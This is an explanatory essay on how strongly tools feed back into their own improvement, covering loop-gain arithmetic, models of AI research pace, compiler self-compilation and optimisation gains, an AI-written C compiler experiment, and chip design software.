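# Tools that improve their own production: what compilers, chip design software and AI-written research code show about feedback strength

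## Recursive loops and how their strength is measured

A recursive loop is a process in which a tool's output improves how the next version of that tool is made. Toolmaking has always involved some loops of this kind. For example, a more accurate lathe cuts better screws, which are then used to build an even more accurate lathe. Computing has many such loops because engineers design software and hardware with other software and hardware. The subject has drawn new attention now that AI companies use AI systems to write code for training later AI systems. Some researchers expect that loop to make progress speed up, perhaps enough to cause the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

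The evidence on how much such feedback helps in practice comes from four loops. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions for a processor. Many compilers also translate their own source code, so a compiler that produces faster programs can also produce a faster compiler. Engineers design and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which runs on processors that earlier versions of it helped design. In learned chip placement, an AI system whose training runs on AI chips decides where to put the large blocks of a later AI chip, such as its memories. AI models now also write research code and kernels for training their successors, where a kernel is a small, heavily used program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication.

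### What counts as a recursive loop

A loop is recursive if the tool's output feeds back into the work of making its successor. Running a tool on itself, or self-application, looks like recursion and often accompanies it, but each can occur without the other. A file compressor can compress its own installer, which shrinks the download but doesn't change how well the compressor handles other files. Conversely, a chip design program can be part of a recursive loop without ever working on its own code, by helping to design a chip that then runs the program faster.

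Most improvement in most tools comes from outside the loop. A company hires more compiler engineers, or customers pay more for faster chips, and the next version is better regardless of how good the present one is. The loop's contribution is how much worse the next version would be if the team had to build it with the previous version of the tool instead of the present one, given the same staff, budget and deadline. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole industry, so estimates usually come from measuring the steps of a loop one at a time.

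Sales revenue is a borderline case. A better AI model earns more, and its maker spends the money on chips for the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an economic feedback loop, separate from the "core loop" in which more capable AI directly raises the rate of algorithmic improvement. The distinction is also useful for older technologies, because revenue can pay for improvements to a tool that contributes nothing to its own design.

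### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

The AI version of this is usually called "recursive self-improvement", though writers disagree about what the term covers. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase, meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at its tasks.

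Later writers have used the phrase both more broadly and more narrowly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they add, "We are not there yet." Clark has since loosened this definition. Cunningham (2026), in a survey of the vocabulary titled *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that in the same month Clark distinguished this autonomous, "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI labs begins to compound.

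According to a note from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only where feedback is strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential, while Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who use it for any feedback at all. People can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. Compilers, for example, have met the loosest definition for decades without ever coming close to producing faster-than-exponential growth.

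In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists, including Cunningham and a colleague at METR, gave up the title phrase as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. It is also better to ask about strength for compilers and chips, because a yes-or-no definition is a poor way to describe a loop that clearly exists but yields very little improvement.

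### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, is the further percentage improvement that a 1% improvement in a tool produces in the next version through the loop alone. If that further improvement is 0.2%, g is 0.2.

Suppose engineers make a tool 10% better, once, and afterwards add nothing of their own. With g at 0.2, the 10% gain brings a further 2% in the next round. That 2% brings 0.4%, then 0.08%, and so on towards a total of 12.5%. In general, each unit of original improvement grows to

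T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives the same series without its leading 1. Subtracting that from the original leaves T − gT = 1, and therefore

T = 1 / (1 − g)

This holds as long as g is below 1. At g = 1, each round adds as much as the one before it, so the sum grows without limit.

| Loop gain g | Total effect, 1/(1 − g) | A one-off 10% gain becomes | Further rounds until 90% of the total has arrived |
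|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 21 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | never |

The formula is much more sensitive to errors in g when g is large. An analyst who puts g at 0.2 when it is 0.1 overestimates the total effect by about an eighth, but confusing 0.8 with 0.9 halves or doubles the estimate. Rough measurements are therefore good enough for weak loops but not for strong ones, which is a problem because the strong loops are the ones people argue about.

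A smaller problem is that the sum treats each percentage gain as a share of the starting level, although the gains compound. The error is slight for weak loops, but at g = 0.9 simple addition gives a tool twice as good as the original, while compounding gives one about 2.6 times as good.

When a tool improves the process that improves it, each step is larger than the last only if g exceeds 1. With g at 0.2, each step is a fifth of the size of the one before. A common account of recursion assumes the first case. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts an agent that makes a linear succession of improvements with one that improves its own ability to improve, and says that each of the second agent's steps yields exponentially more than the last. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) states the condition more carefully for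 AI agents, whose research sustains itself if, without human input, each generation can improve the next by a larger amount than the previous generation managed.

People rarely observe g directly, because a loop usually has several steps. Economists describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, as Cunningham and colleagues show for their models of AI research. In an invented example from chip design, 1% better design software yields a 0.3% faster chip, and a 1% faster chip makes the next version of the software 0.5% better, so the loop gain is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. When every elasticity is below 1, the loop is weaker than its weakest step, and each added step weakens it further.

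Arguments about AI often address one step of the loop but are treated as if they settled the whole. In a 2010 paper that Cunningham quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers formulated a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This can be read as an elasticity of 1 for the step from intelligence to design capacity. The loop gain depends equally on the step from design capacity back to intelligence, which the thesis doesn't cover.

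### Higher levels, faster growth and cycle time

A loop with g below 1 can make a tool permanently better without changing how fast it improves afterwards. In the example with g at 0.2, the tool ends up 12.5% better.

Engineers don't usually stop after one improvement, though. If their own efforts add 10% in every round, the same loop gives 10% in the first round, 12% in the second and 12.4% in the third, levelling off at 12.5% per round. Growth is then 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it doesn't keep accelerating. It also still depends on the engineers, because if they leave, the next three rounds bring only 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%.

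Acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes this from the initial speed-up that comes from automating AI research. After that speed-up, progress may slow down again if the feedback is too weak. A report that AI has doubled the pace of some piece of research could therefore reflect either acceleration or a single step up to a new, steady pace.

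The elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use to test for acceleration can't be substituted for g, although both have a threshold at 1. Loop gain measures how much a single improvement grows after outside effort has stopped, while their elasticity relates the level of a technology to its rate of discovery while researchers keep working. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, the technology improves without limit, roughly as the square of elapsed time, though its percentage growth rate falls. With g at 0.5, a one-off improvement doubles and then stops growing.

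Neither number measures how quickly the loop runs. That requires the cycle time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Ord calls it generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics, and illustrates it with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length, too short for most listeners to notice. In AI development the steps can last months or years. In 2025 Forethought estimated the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it took to train a new leading model. Improvements in chip technology took many months to pass through the factories, and if the loop depended on building new chip factories, each round would take years.

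Such delays can matter as much as the gain. A loop with a g of 0.9 takes 21 further rounds to deliver 90% of its total effect. That is a little over five years if each round lasts three months, but 42 years if each lasts two years, by which time the engineers will probably have replaced the tool.

Ord also warns against merging cycle time into the more familiar doubling time. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its input every two seconds, but it completes cycles twice as often. This difference matters in Ord's models of very rapid growth, which depend on how short each cycle can become.

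### When a tool speeds up only part of the work

A tool rarely produces its next version alone. People also write specifications, wait for tests, hold meetings and pay for computing time. Estimating a loop's strength therefore requires working out how speeding up one part of the job affects the whole job.

The simplest answer is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued the point in 1967. If a part of a job takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

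1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a task takes ten hours, four of them writing code and six waiting for experiments to run. An AI assistant that doubles coding speed saves two hours, and the task goes 1.25 times as fast. An assistant that wrote the code instantly would save four, for a speedup of 1.67, and no further improvement in coding could raise that figure. For small changes the law gives an easy rule: speeding up a part by 1% speeds up the whole by p per cent. The share of the job is the elasticity of that step in the loop.

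Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but people change how they work when part of a job gets faster. Once coding takes little time, a researcher may write more careful analysis, or prepare smaller experiments that answer the same question with less waiting. Economists model such substitutions with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. In the Cobb-Douglas form, each input is raised to a power and the results are multiplied together.

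Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this form to estimate how fast AI research moves. The formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 response to a claim about one of Anthropic's models, is

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Each exponent is also an elasticity: 1% more labour gives about 0.55% more pace, however much labour there is already. To double the pace with labour alone, labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Quadrupling it multiplies the pace by roughly 2.15.

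Greenblatt uses "labour" narrowly, to measure how many times faster the existing staff would have to work, in everything they do, to match what AI assistance gives them. Hiring 3.5 times as many people would achieve much less than making the existing staff 3.5 times faster, and so would an AI that wrote most of the code while people still did the thinking.

The exponents are one researcher's judgement, and Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Doubling the pace takes about 2.7 times the labour if labour's exponent is 0.7, and about ten times if it is 0.3. Company accounts could in principle narrow that range. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to the input's elasticity, so the split between salaries and computing bills would reveal the exponents.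 AI companies publish too little about their spending for anyone to do this well.

Cobb-Douglas has an optimistic feature, which is that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula drops that assumption. In the version that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), it reads

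pace = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, with compute fixed, adding labour pushes the pace towards a ceiling. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law for a job that is half labour, and the pace can at most double. The ceiling rises quickly with σ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 as an example, which corresponds to σ of about 0.83. With equal weights, the ceiling is then 32 times the starting pace.

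Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is the closer description for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and is less sure beyond that. The choice of function affects loop gain as well as ceilings. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour's elasticity stays constant at 0.55. Under CES with equal weights and σ at 0.5, an extra 1% of labour initially raises the pace by 0.5%, but by only 0.2% once labour has quadrupled with compute unchanged. By then, a loop that works by adding labour has lost more than half its strength, even though the tool works as well as before.

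## Compilers that compile themselves, and why the gains stop

The compiler loop is the easiest of the four to study. A large server can complete a round in a few minutes, and engineers can then compare the new compiler with the old one byte by byte. The record is also long, because compilers have compiled themselves since about 1961.

Compilers turn source code, written in a language such as C, into machine code for the processor. Most also optimise the program, rewriting it to give the same results in less time or to take up less space. For example, if a loop multiplies the same two numbers on every pass, the optimiser can move the multiplication in front of the loop so that the processor does it only once. Most of the measurements below concern GCC, the compiler of the GNU free software project, and Clang, a C and C++ compiler that uses the optimiser from LLVM, a library that many other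 compilers share.

GCC and Clang can optimise themselves because they are self-hosting, meaning that their source code is in a language they can compile.

### How the first version runs

Nothing exists yet to compile the first version of a self-hosting compiler, so many projects write that version in another language. Rickard (2023), in *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI*, gives the examples of Go, whose first compiler was in C, and Rust, whose first compiler was in OCaml. The developers then write a second compiler in the new language and compile it with the first.

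In about 1961, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin of MIT took a different route by writing a LISP compiler in LISP itself. The language already had an interpreter, a program that runs source code without first translating it into machine code. Hart and Levin ran their compiler in the interpreter and gave it its own source code as input. This produced a machine-code version of the compiler that could run without the interpreter. In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen quotes the memo in which they described it as the first compiler to have compiled itself in this way, but adds that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might also qualify.

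Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones. Olsen attributes the size of this gain to an inefficient interpreter. If the compiler sped up as much as other programs, compiling itself once made it about 40 times faster. Compiling itself again would have produced the same machine code in less time.

Programmers had another reason besides speed to write a compiler in its own language. *The Compiler in LISP*, an anonymous 1959 memo about an earlier attempt, explains that its author chose LISP over assembly language, a thin notation for machine code, because changes were easier to make, "particularly major ones". The memo also contains a plan for version A of the compiler to compile version B.

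### Why a second round adds nothing

Anyone who builds GCC for their own machine repeats a version of this experiment by default. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a "three-stage bootstrap":

1. The compiler already on the machine compiles GCC's source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, which gives stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it once more, which gives stage 3.

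The build then compares stages 2 and 3, which should be the same. To see why, write S for the source code and A for the old compiler, and let A(S) be the machine code that A produces from S. Then

stage 1 = A(S)

stage 2 = stage 1(S)

stage 3 = stage 2(S)

Stages 1 and 2 are both compiled from S. If both translations were correct, the two stages give the same output for the same input, though one may be faster. Stage 1 compiles S to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles S to produce stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 must be identical, as must every later stage. Stage 2 is a fixed point in the mathematical sense, meaning that applying the process again changes nothing.

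Suppose the source code S contains a new optimiser whose output runs 10% faster than the old compiler's. Stage 1 includes the new optimiser but still runs at the old speed, because the old compiler translated it. Stage 2 runs 10% faster because stage 1 compiled it. Stage 3 is a copy of stage 2, so it runs no faster and its output is no better.

The gains stop because making a compiler run faster doesn't speed up the programs it produces. A compiler that produces faster code can make itself faster by compiling itself, but its source code determines which rewrites the optimiser can perform, and running faster doesn't add any. With fixed source code, the loop gain for output quality is therefore exactly zero.

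The argument assumes that the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A compiler that wrote the current time into its output would fail the comparison without being faulty. A more interesting exception would be a compiler that searched for better code until a time limit ran out, because making it faster would let it search further. GCC's developers rely on determinism and use the fixed point mainly as a test. According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch between stages 2 and 3 normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is "a potentially serious bug". The test is demanding because the new compiler must translate a very large program correctly.

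### What Clang gains from optimising itself

The one-off gain can still be large. The best-documented results come from applying three techniques to Clang:

- Profile-guided optimisation (PGO) adds counters to a program, runs it on typical work, and uses the counts to optimise the parts that run most often.
- Link-time optimisation (LTO) optimises across the boundaries between source files, which a compiler otherwise handles one at a time.
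- BOLT, a tool from Facebook, rearranges the finished machine code so that instructions that run together sit close together in memory.

*BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) introduced the last of these for Facebook's data centres and also tested it on compilers. The paper's later version reports how much faster each variant of Clang 7 built Clang. *Optimizing Clang*, a tutorial in LLVM's documentation, reports the same kind of measurement from a 48-core machine.

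| How Clang 7 was itself built | Time to build Clang, LLVM tutorial | Speed gain over the ordinary build, LLVM tutorial | Speed gain over the ordinary build, BOLT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 253 seconds | – | – |
| PGO and LTO | 203 seconds | 25% | 30% |
| PGO, LTO and BOLT | 180 seconds | 41% | 49% |

These are good gains for a few extra hours of computing. Some of these methods are now used in release builds. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports a gain of about 22% from PGO in those builds. GCC gained less. In the BOLT paper, PGO made GCC 8.2 about 16% faster at building Clang, and adding BOLT brought that to 24%. GCC's own guide gives about 7% for PGO, but that figure is from the much older version 3.3.

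A second round wouldn't make the compiler faster here either. In LLVM's guide to building Clang with PGO, an ordinary Clang compiles the optimised one. If the optimised Clang then compiled the same source code with the same settings and profile, it would produce the same machine code, in about 29% less time on the guide's timings. Collecting the profile again wouldn't help much either, because the optimised Clang makes the same decisions about a given input as the ordinary one, so exact counts of those decisions would be the same.

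BOLT is an especially clear example of how a compiler can get faster without getting better. In LLVM's tutorial, Clang executed almost the same number of instructions before and after BOLT optimized it. But the processor has to wait whenever its instruction cache, a small and very fast memory, doesn't hold the next instruction, and these misses fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions.

The techniques also overlap, because much of what they fix is the same poor arrangement of code. In the paper's tests, BOLT alone made Clang 36% faster, while PGO and LTO together made it 30% faster. Combining all three made it 49% faster, compared with the 77% expected if the gains were independent.

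Some of the gain is also specific to the task. In the tutorial, BOLT optimized Clang using a profile of Clang compiling itself, which cut the time for that job by a further 11%. The saving was only 7% when Clang compiled the database program MySQL, partly because that build used compiler options that the profile hadn't covered. It rose to a little over 8% after LLVM's developers added a profile of the MySQL build.

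### Proebsting's law

Compilers do get better over the years, because people keep changing their source code. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a half-joking law that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He was playing on Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His estimate assumed that optimisation made a typical program about four times faster, and that this had taken researchers 36 years. That is two doublings in 36 years, or 3.9% a year.

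Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test Proebsting had suggested, comparing standard benchmark programs compiled with and without optimisation on the same workstation. Optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers and text 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs, which mostly do arithmetic on decimal numbers, 8.1 times faster. Scott spread those gains over the 45 years since 1955 and put them at about 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year.

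One of Scott's benchmark programs was GCC itself, which ran 2.8 times as fast with full optimisation as without. Four decades of research on optimisation had therefore made a compiler roughly 2.8 times as fast, a gain that hardware improving at 60% a year would match in a little over two years. The true contribution may be somewhat larger, since the "unoptimised" programs still benefited from a few simple improvements that Scott couldn't switch off.

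*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) argues that 4% a year probably overstates the gains, and that tracking the gap between optimised and unoptimised code is an "obvious but wrong" way to test the law. Unoptimised code is a poor stand-in for an old compiler's output because the basic translation has changed too. A better test would run old and new compilers on the same programs and the same machine, but this is hard to do over decades because every compiler has to support both the programs and the machine.

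In *On Proebsting's Law*, the programmer zeux (2022) tested the law over a shorter period by comparing LLVM 2.7, from April 2010, with LLVM 11, from August 2020, on a graphics library. The newer version mostly produced code that ran 10% to 20% faster, while the law predicts about 50%. zeux suggested changing the law's doubling time from 18 years to 50 and added that the interval keeps growing. The test took one evening and covered a single library that zeux had already carefully tuned by hand, so ordinary programs may well have gained more.

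Newer releases still bring improvements. *GCC 15* (Christina, 2025) reports gains of 3% to 5% on a standard set of benchmarks for Arm processors. Intel (2025) measured an 11% improvement between GCC 14 and GCC 15 on scientific programs, at the optimisation setting most people use. Most of that came from vectorisation, in which one instruction processes several numbers at once. GCC's developers had allowed only a very limited form of it at this setting since GCC 12, because they worried it would make programs larger, and they relaxed the limit in GCC 15. Compilers themselves will probably gain little from this change, because they spend most of their time following branches and looking things up, and have few long runs of arithmetic to vectorise.

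| Comparison | Total gain in program speed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate, 1998 | 4 times in 36 years | 3.9% |
| Scott, whole numbers and text | 3.3 times in 45 years | 2.8% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1 times in 45 years | 4.9% |
| zeux, LLVM from 2010 to 2020 | 1.1 to 1.2 times in 10 years | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| Hardware, as given by Scott | – | 60% |

Our World in Data gives a similar rate for hardware, with computing capacity doubling every year and a half from 1975 to 2009. The gap is smaller for the decade that zeux tested. Transistor counts still doubled about every two years, but by then chipmakers were using many of the extra transistors to add processor cores, which do little for a program that runs on only one.

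Meanwhile, compilers became slower to use. LLVM 11 took 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7 to compile the graphics library at the usual optimisation settings. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GCC, using an artificially generated program. Compile time rose by about 42% over the nine years between versions 5 and 14, while the compiled programs got faster. The developers had used the extra speed, and more, to optimise other people's programs, so compile time alone would make the loop seem to have made compilers worse.

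### From a faster compiler back to better code

A faster compiler doesn't produce better output unless developers change its source code. The extra speed might help them do that, either by leaving room for more optimisation or by saving them time.

An optimiser faces search problems too hard to solve completely, and users won't wait long for an answer. If the compiler gets 10% faster, its developers can add 10% more searching without anyone noticing a delay. zeux's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra searching helps. LLVM 11 took 2.2 times as long to compile code as its predecessor, and the code it produced was 10% to 20% faster. If the extra compile time alone explains the improvement, 1% more compile time makes the compiled program 0.12% to 0.23% faster. Since the compiler is one of the programs it compiles, those are also estimates of the loop gain. At that strength, a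 one-off 10% improvement would eventually become 11% to 13%.

This is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. It leaves out the contribution of engineers who thought of better rewrites during those ten years, which makes the loop look stronger than it is. It also treats all the extra compile time as useful, which makes the loop look weaker.

A faster compiler could also save its developers time, because they have to compile it whenever they test a change. Suppose, as a guess, that they spend a tenth of their working time waiting for builds. By Amdahl's law, the 41% speedup from LLVM's tutorial would then make their work about 3% faster overall. If they had worked that much faster throughout the decade that zeux measured, they would have reached LLVM 11 less than four months earlier. If the improvement in code also rises in proportion to the work put in, the loop gain by this route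 is only 0.01 to 0.02 per ten-year round.

A faster compiler doesn't shorten most of the remaining work. GCC 14, for instance, added support for parts of new versions of C and C++ and for a new generation of AMD processors, according to SUSE. Somebody had to read the specifications and decide how the compiler should handle them. Developers also have to agree on trade-offs, such as whether faster scientific programs are worth a little extra code size. And they have to be careful, because a mistake in an optimiser can silently break other people's programs.

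*Minotaur* (2023) illustrates several of these limits. It describes a program that automatically searches for optimisations that LLVM has missed. On a standard set of benchmarks, the program's optimisations produced speedups of only 1.5% on an Intel processor and 1.2% on an AMD one. The paper attributes these small gains to the effort that compiler engineers had already put into those benchmarks. Optimisations found automatically also still have to be accepted into the compiler. Ten missing floating-point optimisations had been reported to LLVM's developers, and by the time the paper was written, LLVM had adopted five, three were awaiting patch review, and two were still under discussion.

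Machine learning can also make some of a compiler's decisions. Google's MLGO replaces some of LLVM's hand-written rules with a trained model. One of these rules decides when to inline a short function, which means copying it into the places that use it instead of jumping to it each time. In 2021, Google's engineers reported programs up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's strongest setting for reducing size. More recent work with language models has produced similar gains. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, lists reductions of 3.0%, 5.3%, 7.3% and 8.5% against that setting, but notes that the studies are hard to compare because they used different test programs and versions of LLVM.

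The fixed-point argument also applies to a compiler that uses a trained model. Once training has finished, the model is just another part of the compiler, and compiling the compiler again won't change it. To improve the compiler further, somebody has to train a better model, just as somebody previously had to write a better rule.

### When self-hosting costs speed

If self-hosting created strong feedback, giving it up ought to be expensive. Two well-known projects suggest otherwise.

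The Go team at Google moved its compiler from C to Go in version 1.5, released in 2015. They did most of the conversion with an automatic translator, which produced clumsy Go code, and the release notes warned that builds would take about twice as long. The new compiler could benefit from every improvement to Go's optimiser, but it started out much slower than the old one. At 4% a year, the rate in Proebsting's law, better optimisation alone would take about 18 years to make up a factor of two. The team expected to recover the lost speed by tidying up the compiler's code instead. They accepted the slowdown because they preferred working in Go to working in C, a reason similar to the preference for LISP in the 1959 memo.

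TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its compiler was originally written in TypeScript, but in March 2025 Microsoft announced that it was porting the compiler to Go, which made it about ten times faster. Go had a good compiler by then, and Go programs can divide work among several processor cores more easily than JavaScript programs can. TypeScript's compiler would no longer compile itself, but the port gave it a far larger speedup than Clang got from all its self-optimisation.

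TypeScript, however, had little feedback to lose. Its compiler mainly checks programs for errors and turns them into JavaScript, which a separate program, the JavaScript engine, translates into machine code. Better output from the TypeScript compiler therefore did little to make the compiler itself run faster. Although the compiler compiled itself for years, this self-application involved almost no recursion, and the speed came from elsewhere.

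Both teams had gained mostly convenience from self-hosting. Developers who use their own language every day notice its faults, and anyone who knows the language can contribute to the compiler. Proebsting suggested that research on programming languages might do better to focus on programmers' productivity than on optimisation. Improving productivity could produce stronger feedback than faster machine code, because it affects the large part of the work that a faster compiler doesn't speed up, though it is much harder to measure.

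### The C compiler written by Claude agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that dealt with this part of the work directly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch over two weeks. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. Carlini, a researcher at the company, wrote the tests and the surrounding software but mostly let the agents choose their own tasks.

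The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also compiled the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini considered the project very expensive compared with ordinary Claude use, but far cheaper than writing the compiler himself, let alone hiring a team.

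Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation switched off. It also relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. When Carlini tried to fix some of these problems, new features often broke old ones.

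The project also used GCC as a reference. All 16 agents were stuck on the same bugs when compiling Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could work on a different bug. The agents could progress quickly partly because they could be checked against an existing, mature compiler.

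Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code two weeks later in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the compiler a milestone for AI programming and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Its design closely followed LLVM and GCC, whose code Lattner says was clearly part of Claude's training data. "I see nothing novel in this implementation", he wrote, and he thought some of its design choices served to pass the tests and would not work well on other programs. By his account, compilers had advanced mainly through new ideas about representing and optimising programs, and through getting groups of people to cooperate.

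Claude's compiler can't compile itself, because it is written in Rust and accepts only C. Even a version written in C would gain nothing from compiling itself, because GCC would produce faster machine code. The project reduced the effort of writing and debugging a compiler, which faster compilation barely reduces. That saving would form a recursive loop only if the software Claude writes helped make a better Claude, and this compiler did not.

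Carlini used the same task to measure progress across the Claude 4 series. The first models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux because Anthropic had trained a better model, and the compilers written by earlier models played no part in that improvement.

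## Chip design software and the rising difficulty of chips

Much chip design software searches for a good solution until the schedule runs out. On a faster computer, it can try more arrangements of a circuit, or test more of the circuit's behaviour, in the same number of weeks. The speed of one generation of chips can therefore affect the quality of the next. The compiler loop lacked this link, because a faster compiler produces the same machine code, only sooner.

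In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA described a loop of this kind. Its engineers now run EDA software on the company's Vera processors to design its next CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (the chips that do most AI work). NVIDIA calls this a "continuous feedback loop".

### From a description to a finished chip

Engineers first decide what the chip should do and how to divide the work among its parts. They then rely heavily on software, most of it from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens.

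1. Engineers write a hardware description, a text that looks much like a computer program. They usually write it at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying what data the chip stores and how that data changes at each tick of its clock.
2. A simulator runs the description as if it were a chip, and engineers compare its behaviour with the specification.
3. Logic synthesis translates the description into a netlist, which lists small standard circuits, called cells, and the connections between them. One cell might compute AND, and another might add two binary digits.
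4. Placement software gives every cell and memory a position on the chip. Google's AlphaChip does part of this step with machine learning.
5. Routing software draws the wires. If a signal would arrive too late for the next clock tick, engineers change the layout or go back to the description.
6. Verification continues throughout. Besides simulating, engineers use formal verification tools, which try to prove that the design can never break a given rule. Simulation can't prove this, because it covers only the cases that somebody tried.
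7. Mask preparation turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which a factory projects light onto silicon. Light spreads as it passes through such fine patterns, so the software distorts the shapes on the mask to make the printed ones come out right.

The factory then builds the chip layer by layer, and engineers test the first samples. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and order new masks, a step called a respin.

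### Where faster computers help

Simulation, formal verification and parts of layout still depend on fast CPUs, according to NVIDIA, while GPUs have sped up many other steps. Engineers could use almost unlimited speed for testing. *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the two companies ran tens of trillions of clock cycles of a design within days. They used FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another chip, because ordinary simulation would have been far too slow. A finished chip running at 2 GHz completes ten trillion cycles in under an hour and a half, so the days of testing covered only some hours of the chip's working life.

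Much of the work, such as deciding what to test, doesn't involve waiting for a computer. When a test fails, an engineer has to find out whether the fault lies in the design, the test or the specification. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, puts verification at roughly half of project time. If engineers spend half of that time waiting for machines, which is a guess, then a quarter of the project depends on computer speed. By Amdahl's law, computers 1.5 times as fast would shorten a 24-month project by two months, and infinitely fast ones would shorten it by six.

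Designing and verifying a chip takes much longer than manufacturing it. The design chapter of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), a forecast the chip industry compiled to coordinate its research, gives weeks for manufacturing and months or years for design and verification. Tom's Hardware, in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, reports that commercial designs typically take 18 to 36 months. Respins often add to this time. In Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* (2024), only 14% of projects achieved "first-silicon success", meaning they didn't need a respin.

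Manufacturing, testing, a possible respin and installing the new machines might add another six to twelve months. The cycle time of one chip generation is then about two to four years. Companies can release chips more often by overlapping projects, but each design team can only use computers that have already been built.

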